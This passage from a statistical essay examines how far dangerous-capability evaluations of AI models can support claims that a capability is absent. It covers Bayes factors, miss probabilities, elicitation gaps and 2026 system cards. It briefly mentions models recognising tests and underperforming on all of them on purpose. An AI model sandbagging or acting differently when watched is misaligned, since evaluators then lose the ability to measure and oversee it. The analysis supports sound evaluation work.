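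Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures, separately for each task and for experts and students. No difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction, and OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift". It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome.

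Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the correction is meant for researchers who search many outcomes without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. Marcus called the correction the opposite of p-hacking, the practice of trying many tests until one is significant, because it made a real result look insignificant.

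Marcus was right that total accuracy was the natural test of that question, but some of his other arguments are weaker. On all five tasks, more experts reached a high score in the GPT-4 group than in the group without it. Marcus compared this to five coin tosses all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the results were not independent. If chance had put the better researchers in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably have done better on all five tasks.

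Marcus also pointed to one task on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. That difference has a one-sided p-value of 0.17, and it is even weaker evidence if someone picks the task after seeing the results.

OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects and that, in such tests, false negatives may do far more harm than false positives. Walsh (2024) argued that neither this study nor RAND's similar one should be considered conclusive. OpenAI could have avoided the argument over the correction by naming total accuracy as its single primary outcome in advance, as Hong and colleagues later did with completion of the three core tasks. The result now matters mainly for its statistical lesson, since GPT-4 is long out of date.

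### When reversed tests need a correction

In a reversed test, a false positive means declaring a dangerous capability absent, so a correction for multiple tests makes the developer's task harder. Whether the developer needs this correction depends on what it wants to claim.

A developer that makes ten separate claims, such as "the model is below the threshold for cyberattacks", needs to correct for multiple testing. A model exactly at the threshold on all ten capabilities would have up to a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one test. With a Bonferroni correction and a 5 per cent threshold, each capability needs 104 clean trials instead of 59.

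Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a less strict correction based on the Simes test. It compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.5 per cent, the second smallest with 1 per cent, and so on up to 5 per cent for the largest. A significant result from the basic form of the test shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold, which is far less than a developer needs.

The developer needs no correction if it makes a single claim, that every capability is below its threshold, and makes it only when all ten tests pass at the 5 per cent level. If the claim is false, at least one capability is at or above its threshold. The test for that capability has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that all ten pass is also at most 5 per cent, whether or not the tests are independent.

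This is consistent with the figure of 60 per cent for ten claims, because the 5 per cent limit is the chance of passing a model that should fail, while the 60 per cent is the probability, given the evidence, that all ten claims are true.

The joint claim is hard to establish even when the model is safe. A model with a 1 per cent success rate on each of ten capabilities has a 55 per cent chance of failing all 59 trials on any given capability, but only a 0.3 per cent chance of doing so on all ten, if the results are independent. With 124 trials per capability and up to two successes allowed on each, the model has a 25 per cent chance of staying within that limit on all ten. Raising that chance to about 90 per cent takes 234 trials per capability, with up to six successes allowed on each.

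### Multiplicity and prior odds

The Bayes factor for one capability does not change when the evaluators test nine others. Bayesians account for multiple tests through the prior odds instead. Suppose the evaluators think there is an even chance that the model has none of ten independent capabilities. They must then give each capability a 93 per cent probability of being absent before the test. If they gave each one even odds, they would be assuming a 1 in 1,024 chance that the model has none.

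If a model is tested for ten dangerous capabilities, starting from even odds on each, and fails all 20 trials for each one, then a uniform prior on the success rate when a capability is present gives a 95 per cent probability that any given capability is absent. The probability that all ten are absent is only 63 per cent. The Bayes factor for this joint claim is about 1,700, but most of that offsets the claim's low prior probability.

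Raising the prior odds of absence works like a Bonferroni correction, because it then takes more evidence to conclude that any one capability is present. This makes sense for a geneticist testing thousands of genes, most of which probably have no effect on a disease. In a capability evaluation, however, testing for another capability does not make the others less likely to be present, so the prior odds should come from other evidence, such as how well earlier models did.

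Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), presenting the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* framework, say that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. The model reduces false alarms by pulling unusual results towards the average. But this also lowered the 10 per cent success rate on the cyberattack benchmark to an estimate of 4.3 per cent, so developers should still check each capability's own results before relying on the pooled ones.

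### Selective reporting

Corrections and prior odds do not help if a developer reports only its favourable results. Suppose a model has a success rate of 5 per cent and the developer gives it 20 trials on each of ten benchmarks. The model has a 36 per cent chance of no successes on each benchmark, so if the results are independent, there is about a 99 per cent chance that it has no successes on at least one. The developer could publish only that benchmark and report a Bayes factor of 2.8 against a 5 per cent success rate, or 21 against a uniform prior on the rate.

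A reader who knew about the selection would ask how likely the developer was to have any clean result to publish. This was certain if the model could never succeed and 99 per cent likely if its success rate was 5 per cent, so the correct Bayes factor against the 5 per cent rate is 1.01. Reversed tests are just as vulnerable to this selection. With 59 trials on each of ten benchmarks, a model at the threshold has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one test.

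Selection has distorted published evidence in psychology, where significant results are easier to publish. *A Bayes Factor for Replications of ANOVA Results* (2016) describes a re-analysis of studies that a large replication project had repeated. After allowing for publication bias, the analysts found that the original studies provided little evidence against the null hypothesis.

When testing for dangerous capabilities, a developer is more likely to have an incentive to publish null results than positive ones. Readers can allow for this selection only if they know how many benchmarks the developer ran and how it chose which results to publish. If the developer fixes the list of benchmarks before testing and reports every result, readers don't have to guess.

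## When a capable model fails the test

Every Bayes factor for the 20 failures rests on the assumption that a dangerous model would have had a real chance of success in each trial, but sometimes a test gives even a very capable model no chance. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. On one of them, the 2,189-question SecEval, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 per cent. The benchmark's software limited each answer to five tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), but the cloud service that ran the model rejected any limit below 16. Every request therefore failed, and the model scored points only when letters in the error messages happened to match correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4 per cent.

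More questions would not have helped, because the model would have failed those too. Without the accidental matches, it would have failed 2,189 times in a row. With a uniform prior, that gives a Bayes factor of 2,190 in favour of the capability being absent.

The likelihoods in a Bayes factor describe how often a model succeeds under a particular test procedure, but a developer wants to know what the model can do. Weak elicitation can make test results as misleading as a software fault can, and so can tasks that do not represent the real activity. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

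### The cap on the Bayes factor

The miss probability, *d*, is the chance that a model with the capability shows no success in a whole evaluation, however many trials the evaluators run. Suppose *d* is 10 per cent. One in ten dangerous models then fails every trial for certain. The other nine in ten behave as the earlier calculations assumed, so with a uniform prior they fail all *n* trials with an average probability of 1/(*n* + 1). Under the danger hypothesis, the probability of a clean result is therefore

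*d* + (1 − *d*)/(*n* + 1)

A model with a success rate of zero still fails every trial with probability 1. Dividing 1 by the expression above gives

Bayes factor for *p* = 0 = (*n* + 1)/(1 + *dn*)

With 20 failures and a miss probability of 10 per cent, the Bayes factor is 21/3, or 7, compared with 21 when the test never misses. At that miss probability, the factor stays below 10 however many trials the evaluators add.

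The cap does not depend on the uniform prior. A clean result has a probability of at least *d* under any danger hypothesis with a miss probability of *d*, and at most 1 under any absence hypothesis, so the Bayes factor for absence cannot exceed 1/*d*.

| Miss probability | 20 failures | 200 failures | 2,000 failures | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 201 | 2,001 | none |
| 1% | 17.5 | 67 | 95 | 100 |
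| 10% | 7.0 | 9.6 | 9.96 | 10 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the miss probability is 10 per cent, evaluators who start at even odds can never be more than 91 per cent sure that the capability is absent. A developer that requires a Bayes factor of 100 needs a miss probability below 1 per cent, however many trials it runs.

We cannot tell from a clean result whether the test missed a dangerous capability. If the model is dangerous, the probability that the test missed its capability is 70 per cent after 20 failures and 96 per cent after 200. The probability rises because a longer run of failures is less likely to be bad luck, whereas a faulty test would produce a long run as readily as a short one.

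### When a result is too good to be true

Bayesian analyses of other kinds of evidence have found similar limits. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine a police line-up in which witnesses pick a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. In 1 per cent of line-ups, some bias leads 90 per cent of witnesses to pick the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. After a few witnesses, further agreement lowers the probability, because an unbiased line-up would have produced some disagreement.

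Clean results can lose strength in this way if the absence hypothesis allows some successes, but not if it is *p* = 0, since a model that can never succeed is certain to fail every time. Suppose a safe model succeeds in 1 per cent of trials and a dangerous one in 5 per cent, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the test is broken and hides every success by either model. The Bayes factor for the safe rate peaks at about 4.4 after 75 failures, then falls to 1.4 after 300. By then even the safe model should have succeeded about three times, so the most likely explanation is that the test does not work.

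Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make a related point about catastrophic risk in *Probing the Improbable*. An expert's estimate of the risk is conditional on the expert's argument being sound. Suppose an expert estimates the risk at one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it is flawed. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's estimate.

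Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Capability evaluations are probably no more reliable than those papers. Anyone who gets a Bayes factor in the thousands from a single evaluation should therefore look for faults in the test before treating the result as overwhelming evidence.

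### Shared faults and reversed tests

Spreading the trials over several benchmarks does not raise the cap if the same fault affects all of them. For ten benchmarks with two failures on each, the Bayes factor was 21 if the benchmarks shared one success rate and 59,049 if their rates were unrelated. A 10 per cent chance that a shared fault makes a capable model fail every trial reduces these factors to 7 and just under 10.

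Tests with different weaknesses can raise the cap. If two methods each miss 10 per cent of capable models, and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of capable models get past both, so the cap rises to 100. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend a second, independent argument in case the first is flawed. Two evaluations by one team using the same prompts and tools would seldom be independent.

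Some of the faults that Berriche and colleagues found were very specific. The token limit affected only GPT-5.4, and only on SecEval, so a second benchmark with its own software would probably have exposed it. This is a reason to run several benchmarks even when they measure much the same thing. These benchmarks seem to, since a single underlying dimension accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in ten models' scores across 23 tasks.

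Reversed tests have the same problem. A model with a success rate of exactly 5 per cent has a 4.8 per cent chance of failing 59 trials in a row, and the test's guarantee depends on that figure. With a miss probability of 10 per cent, the chance of failing every trial rises to 14.4 per cent, and more trials can never bring it below 10. Upper confidence bounds and e-values are affected too, because they also concern the success rate under the test procedure. On SecEval, GPT-5.4 had about seven accidental matches in 2,189 questions, a result that would have rejected a 5 per cent threshold with a p-value far below one in a billion.

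### How much elicitation raises scores

Weak elicitation can lower a model's success rate without reducing it to zero. If poor prompts cut the rate from 20 to 1 per cent, the chance of 20 straight failures rises from 1 to 82 per cent. More trials can overcome this, since even at the 1 per cent rate, 300 trials would produce at least one success 95 per cent of the time. More trials will not help if the task requires a tool the model lacks or more work than the test allows.

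How much work a model is allowed to do makes a large difference on some tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 leading models far larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. The models could also submit any number of answers and got credit if any was correct.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in score (percentage points) |
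|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to measure the most they could do. Newer models generally did better with large budgets, partly because they solved harder tasks. A test that keeps the same small budget from year to year may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the previous one.

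More trials cannot always replace longer ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on those where the model worked step by step in a persistent computer environment. Many dangerous cyber tasks also involve this step-by-step work, which suggests that many short trials could miss a capability that a few long ones would reveal.

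Allowing many submissions suits threats such as hacking, where an attacker can often tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if not. It suits biological threats less well, because someone following a model's advice may not find out for weeks which of its answers was right. In runs where the models got no feedback, McFadyen and colleagues found that scores fell on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or last submission.

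Larger token budgets sometimes add very little. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that raising the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely increased success on hacking exercises. This is some evidence against a hidden capability, but only with the tools and prompts used. McFadyen and colleagues likewise warn that a flat curve in their results does not rule out larger gains with other methods.

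The choice of scaffold can matter more than the budget. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the problems in a software benchmark with a simple scaffold and 62.2 per cent with the best public one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do, and that METR treats its published measurements as reasonable lower bounds. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research has found gains from elicitation comparable to those from training with five to 20 times as much computing power.

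Gains of this size make it hard to justify a miss probability close to zero for a test with a small budget and a basic scaffold. But none of these figures is a miss probability, because an average gain of 12 points does not show how often a capable model would have failed everything.

### Tasks that do not match the real activity

Evaluators usually give a model a safer or shorter proxy for the dangerous task, and if it fails, they infer that it could not do the dangerous task itself. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states that this inference requires success at the proxy to be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is another route to the same harm, a model could fail the proxy and still be dangerous.

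ProtocolQA, a set of questions that several developers have used, shows how a proxy can be misleading. The model has to find errors that the designers introduced into public laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. A model that missed the errors might still be useful to that attacker.

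Ho and Berg nonetheless consider poor scores on biology benchmarks a good sign that a model adds little risk. They find high scores much harder to interpret, because benchmarks leave out most of the complications of real laboratory work. Taking reassurance from poor scores is reasonable when the benchmark tests an easier version of the real task or a step that no attacker could skip. The Singapore Consensus also describes AI agents as less reliable on real tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. Overestimating ability in this way is the safer error when the claim is that a model lacks a capability.

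Ho and Berg expect laboratory trials to overstate uplift if the organisers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and to understate it if participants have less time and motivation than an attacker. In the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and limited time, so both errors were possible.

Kaur explains why, in general, a larger test cannot fix a poor choice of tasks. Suppose a model responds harmfully only to a kind of request that users often send but the test almost never includes. Even a very long test with no harmful responses would then put no upper limit on how often the model causes harm in use. Any such limit needs an assumption linking the test to real use.

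Kaur also compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

### Measuring the miss probability

Kaur's analysis of red-team campaigns suggests how to measure what a clean result is worth. If *q*₁ is the probability that a procedure succeeds on a model with the capability, and *q*₀ the probability that it appears to succeed on a model without it, one failed run gives

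Bayes factor for absence = (1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)

This is why the earlier factors were 9, for rates of 90 and 10 per cent, and 1.5, for rates of 90 and 85 per cent. Five independent failed runs of the second procedure give a combined factor of only 7.6, less than a single failed run of the first. Because both procedures have the same success rate on capable models, Kaur argues that a method's success rate alone, which is what red teams usually report, is not enough to determine how strongly a failure counts as evidence that a model lacks the capability.

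If a capability test is graded carefully, a model without the capability almost never appears to succeed, so *q*₀ is close to zero. If each run is a complete evaluation with many trials, 1 − *q*₁ is close to the miss probability, and the formula becomes 1/*d*.

Evaluators can estimate *q*₁ by running the whole evaluation on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and seeing whether the capability shows up. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them, and that nobody can weigh a null result without this figure.

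Kaur also warns against miscounting trials. An expert who sends a model 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with no information from the first, for example with a different expert.

Estimating the miss probability precisely requires many control models, because it concerns capable models in general. Repeated runs on one control show only how often the test misses the capability in that model. If an evaluation detects the capability in all five control models, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss probability is still 45 per cent. With a uniform prior on the miss probability, the posterior mean is one in seven, and the Bayes factor for the 20 failures is 5.4. To bring the upper bound below 10 per cent, the evaluation would have to detect the capability in 29 out of 29 controls. Few dangerous capabilities are known to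 exist in that many models, so the number of controls may limit the evidence more than the number of trials does.

The controls must also resemble the model under test. A control far above the threshold may succeed even with poor elicitation, which would make the test look more sensitive than it is. Developers could train a control to have the capability, but it might then respond to prompts that would not work on other models.

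A control model might not have exposed the fault in SecEval either, because the other nine models' requests went through. Evaluators can catch such faults by giving the tested model some easy questions through the same software. If the model fails those too, the fault is probably in the software.

### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. More thorough testing of the current kind would not change this, they argue, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance.

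In the main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in a benchmark. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts. If evaluators had set a threshold of 10 per cent, more trials with the original setup would have produced stronger and stronger evidence that the capability was absent.

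They add that a model can learn from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks while working on the whole task, and tests of the separate parts would not reveal this.

Positive controls do not fully answer the argument, because they only measure how often current methods miss capabilities that someone has already found in another model. They cannot measure how often those methods miss capabilities that nobody has yet drawn out of any model, so for a claim about everything a model could ever do, both the miss probability and the cap it sets on the Bayes factor are unknown.

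A developer can make a narrower claim, however. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines adequate elicitation relative to the effort a motivated attacker would make. Evaluators then need to show only that the model stays below the threshold when they make that much effort. The miss probability for this claim is the chance that such attackers would find a capability that the evaluators did not. Controls and competing teams can help estimate it. According to the paper, how much elicitation is enough remains an open question, because evaluators can always try some further improvement.

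Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. They think evaluators may be justified in assuming adequate elicitation for misuse if they have advantages that attackers lack. For example, evaluators could fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, with review by outside experts. They doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. They also see no way to justify the assumption for an AI system that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to elicit.

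The narrower claim is therefore most defensible when the developer controls access to the model, specifies which attackers the claim covers and reports how its tests performed on controls. The developer also needs to renew the claim as elicitation improves. If the developer publishes the model's weights, or someone steals them, attackers can fine-tune the model as freely as the evaluators did and have unlimited time to find better methods. Evaluators might then have to raise a miss probability of 10 per cent to 50 per cent, which would limit the Bayes factor to 2 however many clean trials they ran.

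## From a Bayes factor to a claim about a threshold

A Bayes factor of 21 is not enough by itself for a developer to claim that a model is below its threshold. Evaluators who began with a 10 per cent probability that the model lacks the capability would end at 70 per cent, which leaves a 30 per cent chance that it has the capability. Whether the developer can accept that risk depends on how the harm of releasing a dangerous model compares with the harm of holding back a safe one.

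### The cost of each error

Kaur gives a rule for this decision. The developer should release the model only if the probability that it is dangerous, times the cost of releasing a dangerous model, is no more than the probability that it is safe, times the cost of an unnecessary delay. If *L* is the first cost divided by the second, the posterior odds of absence have to be at least *L*, so

required Bayes factor for absence = *L* ÷ prior odds of absence

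In Kaur's example, a regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay needs a Bayes factor of 100.

| Probability of absence before the test | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 | 111 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |

With prior odds of 1 to 9, the Bayes factor of 21 would permit release only if releasing a dangerous model were at most 2.3 times as bad as a delay. If the rival hypothesis is a success rate of exactly 5 per cent, a Bayes factor of 100 requires 90 failures in a row, and a factor of 900 requires 133.

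In the bottom row, a developer that is already 99 per cent sure the capability is absent needs almost no evidence from the test, even if it treats a mistaken release as 100 times worse than a delay. Its prior odds therefore need as much justification as its test results. The prior odds must also compare the same hypotheses as the Bayes factor, such as success rates below 5 per cent against higher ones.

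Kaur's rule allows only two choices, release or delay, but a developer can often release a model with safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent 90% of the expected harm, *L* falls from 100 to 10, and the required Bayes factor falls with it.

### Where prior odds could come from

The most obvious source for the prior odds is the previous model. Suppose the evaluators finished testing it 90 per cent sure that it lacked the capability. If they think there is a 20 per cent chance that the improvements in its successor are enough to cross the threshold, the probability that the successor lacks the capability is 72 per cent before testing. The prior odds are then about 2.6 to 1, down from 9 to 1.

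Engineers who assess safety-critical software use earlier systems in a similar way. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists the record of similar systems among the evidence an assessor can use before testing, along with formal analysis of the code. It also cites work on new systems that improve on the ones they replace. A predecessor's good record is reassuring in those cases because an improved safety system should fail less often. But an improved AI model is more likely to have a dangerous capability, so evaluators should usually be less sure that it lacks the capability than they were for its predecessor.

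Any fault in the previous model's test also affects the prior odds for the new model. If the same weak prompts failed to elicit the capability in both models, evaluators who multiply the old posterior odds by the new Bayes factor treat two results from one flawed procedure as independent evidence.

Results on related capabilities can move the prior odds in either direction. A model that cannot do an easier task that the dangerous capability requires probably lacks that capability. If a model outperforms experts on neighbouring tasks, the prior odds that it lacks the capability should be lower.

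Forecasts are another possible source, but they can be badly wrong. Before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a panel of forecasters expected 27 per cent of novices with models to complete the core tasks, but only 5 per cent did. The panel erred on the side of caution, but future forecasts may underestimate the risk.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

None of these sources gives evaluators a precise prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, lets an assessor state only the few beliefs they are willing to defend. For example, an assessor might be 90 per cent confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, because its developers had to meet a safety standard that requires this. The method searches all the priors consistent with that belief for the one that gives the claim the least support after testing, and the assessor reports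 that worst case.

A model's success in a capability test corresponds to a failure in software testing. Suppose the claim is that the model's success rate is below 5 per cent, and the evaluators are willing to defend only one belief about that rate. For each such belief, the table gives the lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with it after the model has failed every attempt in a run.

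| The one belief the evaluators will defend | After 20 failures | After 60 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that the success rate is below 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% chance that it is 1% or lower | 70% | 92% | 98% |
| 50% chance that it is zero | 74% | 96% | 99% |

In the first row, the worst prior puts half of its weight just below 5 per cent and half just above. Models on the two sides are almost equally likely to fail every trial, so the confidence does not change. In the third row, the worst prior puts half of its weight on zero and the rest just above 5 per cent, which gives the minimum Bayes factor after 20 failures, 2.8.

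Testing therefore helps only evaluators who can defend some belief that the model may be well below the threshold, and the method does not supply that belief. If the evaluators give a success rate of zero only a 10 per cent chance, their worst-case confidence after 20 failures is 24 per cent, compared with 70 per cent under a uniform prior.

The worst prior also depends on the question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest probability that a system will handle its next *m* demands without failing, which for an AI model is the probability that an attacker's next *m* attempts all fail. If all the evaluators defend about the prior is a 50 per cent chance that the success rate is zero, then after 20 failed attempts the probability that the next 20 also fail could be as low as 83 per cent.

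The prior that produces this figure puts the other half of its probability on a success rate of 4.3 per cent. A much higher rate would probably have produced a success in the test, and a much lower one would probably not produce a success in the next 20 attempts. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, the most worrying rate drops to about 0.5 per cent, and the chance of no success falls to 53 per cent. A model with a success rate far below the 5 per cent threshold can therefore still be likely to succeed for a persistent attacker. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim, set of observations and statistical model.

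Salako and Zhao extend the method to assessors who doubt that trials are independent. In the extreme case of their model, every trial has the same outcome as the first. An AI model with a 5 per cent success rate would then have a 95 per cent chance of failing every trial, however long the evaluation. If the evaluators give this perfect dependence a 10 per cent probability under the danger hypothesis, the Bayes factor for *p* = 0 against that rate cannot exceed about 10.5. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make reliability assessments extremely optimistic.

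### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the model could not cause a given harm even without safeguards. An argument based on capability tests usually has at least four parts:

- The developer has identified the realistic routes to the harm.
- The test tasks represent steps that an attacker could not skip.
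- The evaluators got close to the model's best performance.
- The results show that the model is below the threshold.

A Bayes factor calculated from the trials bears directly only on the fourth part. If the parts are independent and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each, it can be only 81 per cent sure that all four hold. Thousands more trials might raise confidence in the fourth part to 99.9 per cent, but confidence in the whole argument would rise only to 86 per cent. These figures are for the soundness of the argument. The probability that the model is safe may be higher, because the model could still be safe if one part is wrong.

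Some arguments offer several reasons, any one of which would be enough to support the conclusion. If two such reasons are independent and each is 80 per cent likely to hold, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one holds. This gain can disappear if both reasons depend on the same experts or test runs.

Kaur proposes calculating an evidential ceiling for every source in a safety case, so that readers could reject a case whose stated confidence exceeds what its sources could jointly support. Kaur has not worked out how to combine the ceilings and doubts that the idea will suit cases that mix numbers with qualitative judgement. Adding the ceilings would be wrong if the model recognises tests and follows a single policy of underperforming on all of them. Every result would then depend on that policy, so ten tests could reveal no more about the model's ability than knowing the policy would.

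### What developers wrote in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both published statements in 2026 that a model was below a threshold. None of the determinations described here came with a Bayes factor, prior odds or a ratio of losses.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, considers whether the model reaches a threshold called CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was below this threshold, partly because it judged the model weaker in this domain than Claude Mythos 5, which it had already placed below the threshold. This argument is sound, but it is only as strong as the earlier judgement about Mythos 5, which Anthropic had called much less clear than those before it.

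The evidence that Opus 5 was weaker is thin. The two models performed about equally on automated biology tests, and Opus 5 was sometimes ahead. Anthropic relied on observations of how the models worked, including a protein-design project with a 24-hour limit. Mythos 5 ran it once and delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 ran it twice and delivered 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second. If the models were equally able and only one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was Mythos 5's. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated these experiments at scale.

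The same card gives an example of a test that stopped being useful as evidence of absence. Anthropic had a set of "rule-out" tasks in AI research, chosen so that a model that failed them almost certainly could not speed up research dramatically. Opus 5 beat the top human performance thresholds on all but two, and Anthropic says the tasks no longer provide evidence that the model lacks this ability. If anything, passing them is slight evidence that the model has it. For example, if every dangerous model and 90 per cent of safe ones would pass, a pass gives a Bayes factor for absence of 0.9.

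Anthropic's finding on AI research therefore rested mainly on its staff's experience that Opus 5 could not replace them, and on internal measures showing no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The card gives a confidence interval for the model's score on a general capability index, but not for the staff's experience or the internal measures.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes a slightly more capable successor to Mythos 5. Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". The scores alone could not support this, since the model exceeded Anthropic's benchmarks of notable capability on several biology tests. Anthropic relied more on specialists, who reported that the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert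 would catch.

The specialists rated how much the model helped on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. None gave a 4, but only three rated the chemistry scenarios. If each of them counts as a trial, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of such experts who would give a 4 is 63 per cent. Anthropic notes that these weaknesses may have been more pronounced in the version the specialists used, which had been trained without the usual refusals. This possibility modestly reduced Anthropic's confidence.

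In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. No difference is the worrying result here, because it suggests that the model made up for missing expertise. But the exercise is weak evidence in either direction, because it could not have produced a significant difference. With two teams against three, even a perfect separation would have a one in ten chance of occurring by luck.

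Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2. They objected that the finding depended heavily on a few experts' subjective ratings, that one automated test might have given the model too small a budget, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies more on numbers. Its "Critical" level for biology includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI compared the model's scores on four prediction tasks with thresholds it calls indicative, and the model fell short on all four.

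| Prediction task | Astra's best reported score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Whether bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

A survey of 14 outside experts informed the last three thresholds, and OpenAI calls the choice difficult and preliminary. Calculating a Bayes factor from these scores requires an assumption about how dangerous models would score. For example, suppose safe models average 0.50 on the first task and dangerous ones 0.65, and scores in each group follow a bell curve. Astra's score then favours absence of the capability by about 17 to 1 if the standard deviation is 0.05, but by only 2 to 1 if it is 0.10.

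OpenAI did assume the worst case for another kind of uncertainty, by counting the model's refusals to answer biology questions as correct answers. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised the score from 63 to 90 per cent, above the threshold of 80 per cent.

OpenAI also judged Astra to be below its "High" level for AI self-improvement. On one test, the model fixed 78 per cent of 41 bugs from real research experiments, which was below the indicative threshold. The 95 per cent interval for that score runs from 63 to 88 per cent, so chance could explain the shortfall if the threshold were 85 per cent, but not if it were 95 per cent.

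In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had the Critical cybersecurity capabilities it had earlier been unable to rule out. The card also reports that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges set by Irregular, an outside testing company. Taken alone, that result gives a Bayes factor of 8 for absence, with a uniform prior. But in OpenAI's own tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and an operating system, and built working attacks on both. OpenAI was right to give those successes more weight than the seven failures.

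### What a report should disclose

A developer does not have to publish a Bayes factor if it gives readers enough information to calculate one. For a test with a countable result, readers need to know:

- the threshold as a number, with the reason for choosing it and whether the developer set it before testing
- the exact numbers of successes and trials, and what counted as a trial
- how many attempts the model made at each task, and how strongly their results were correlated
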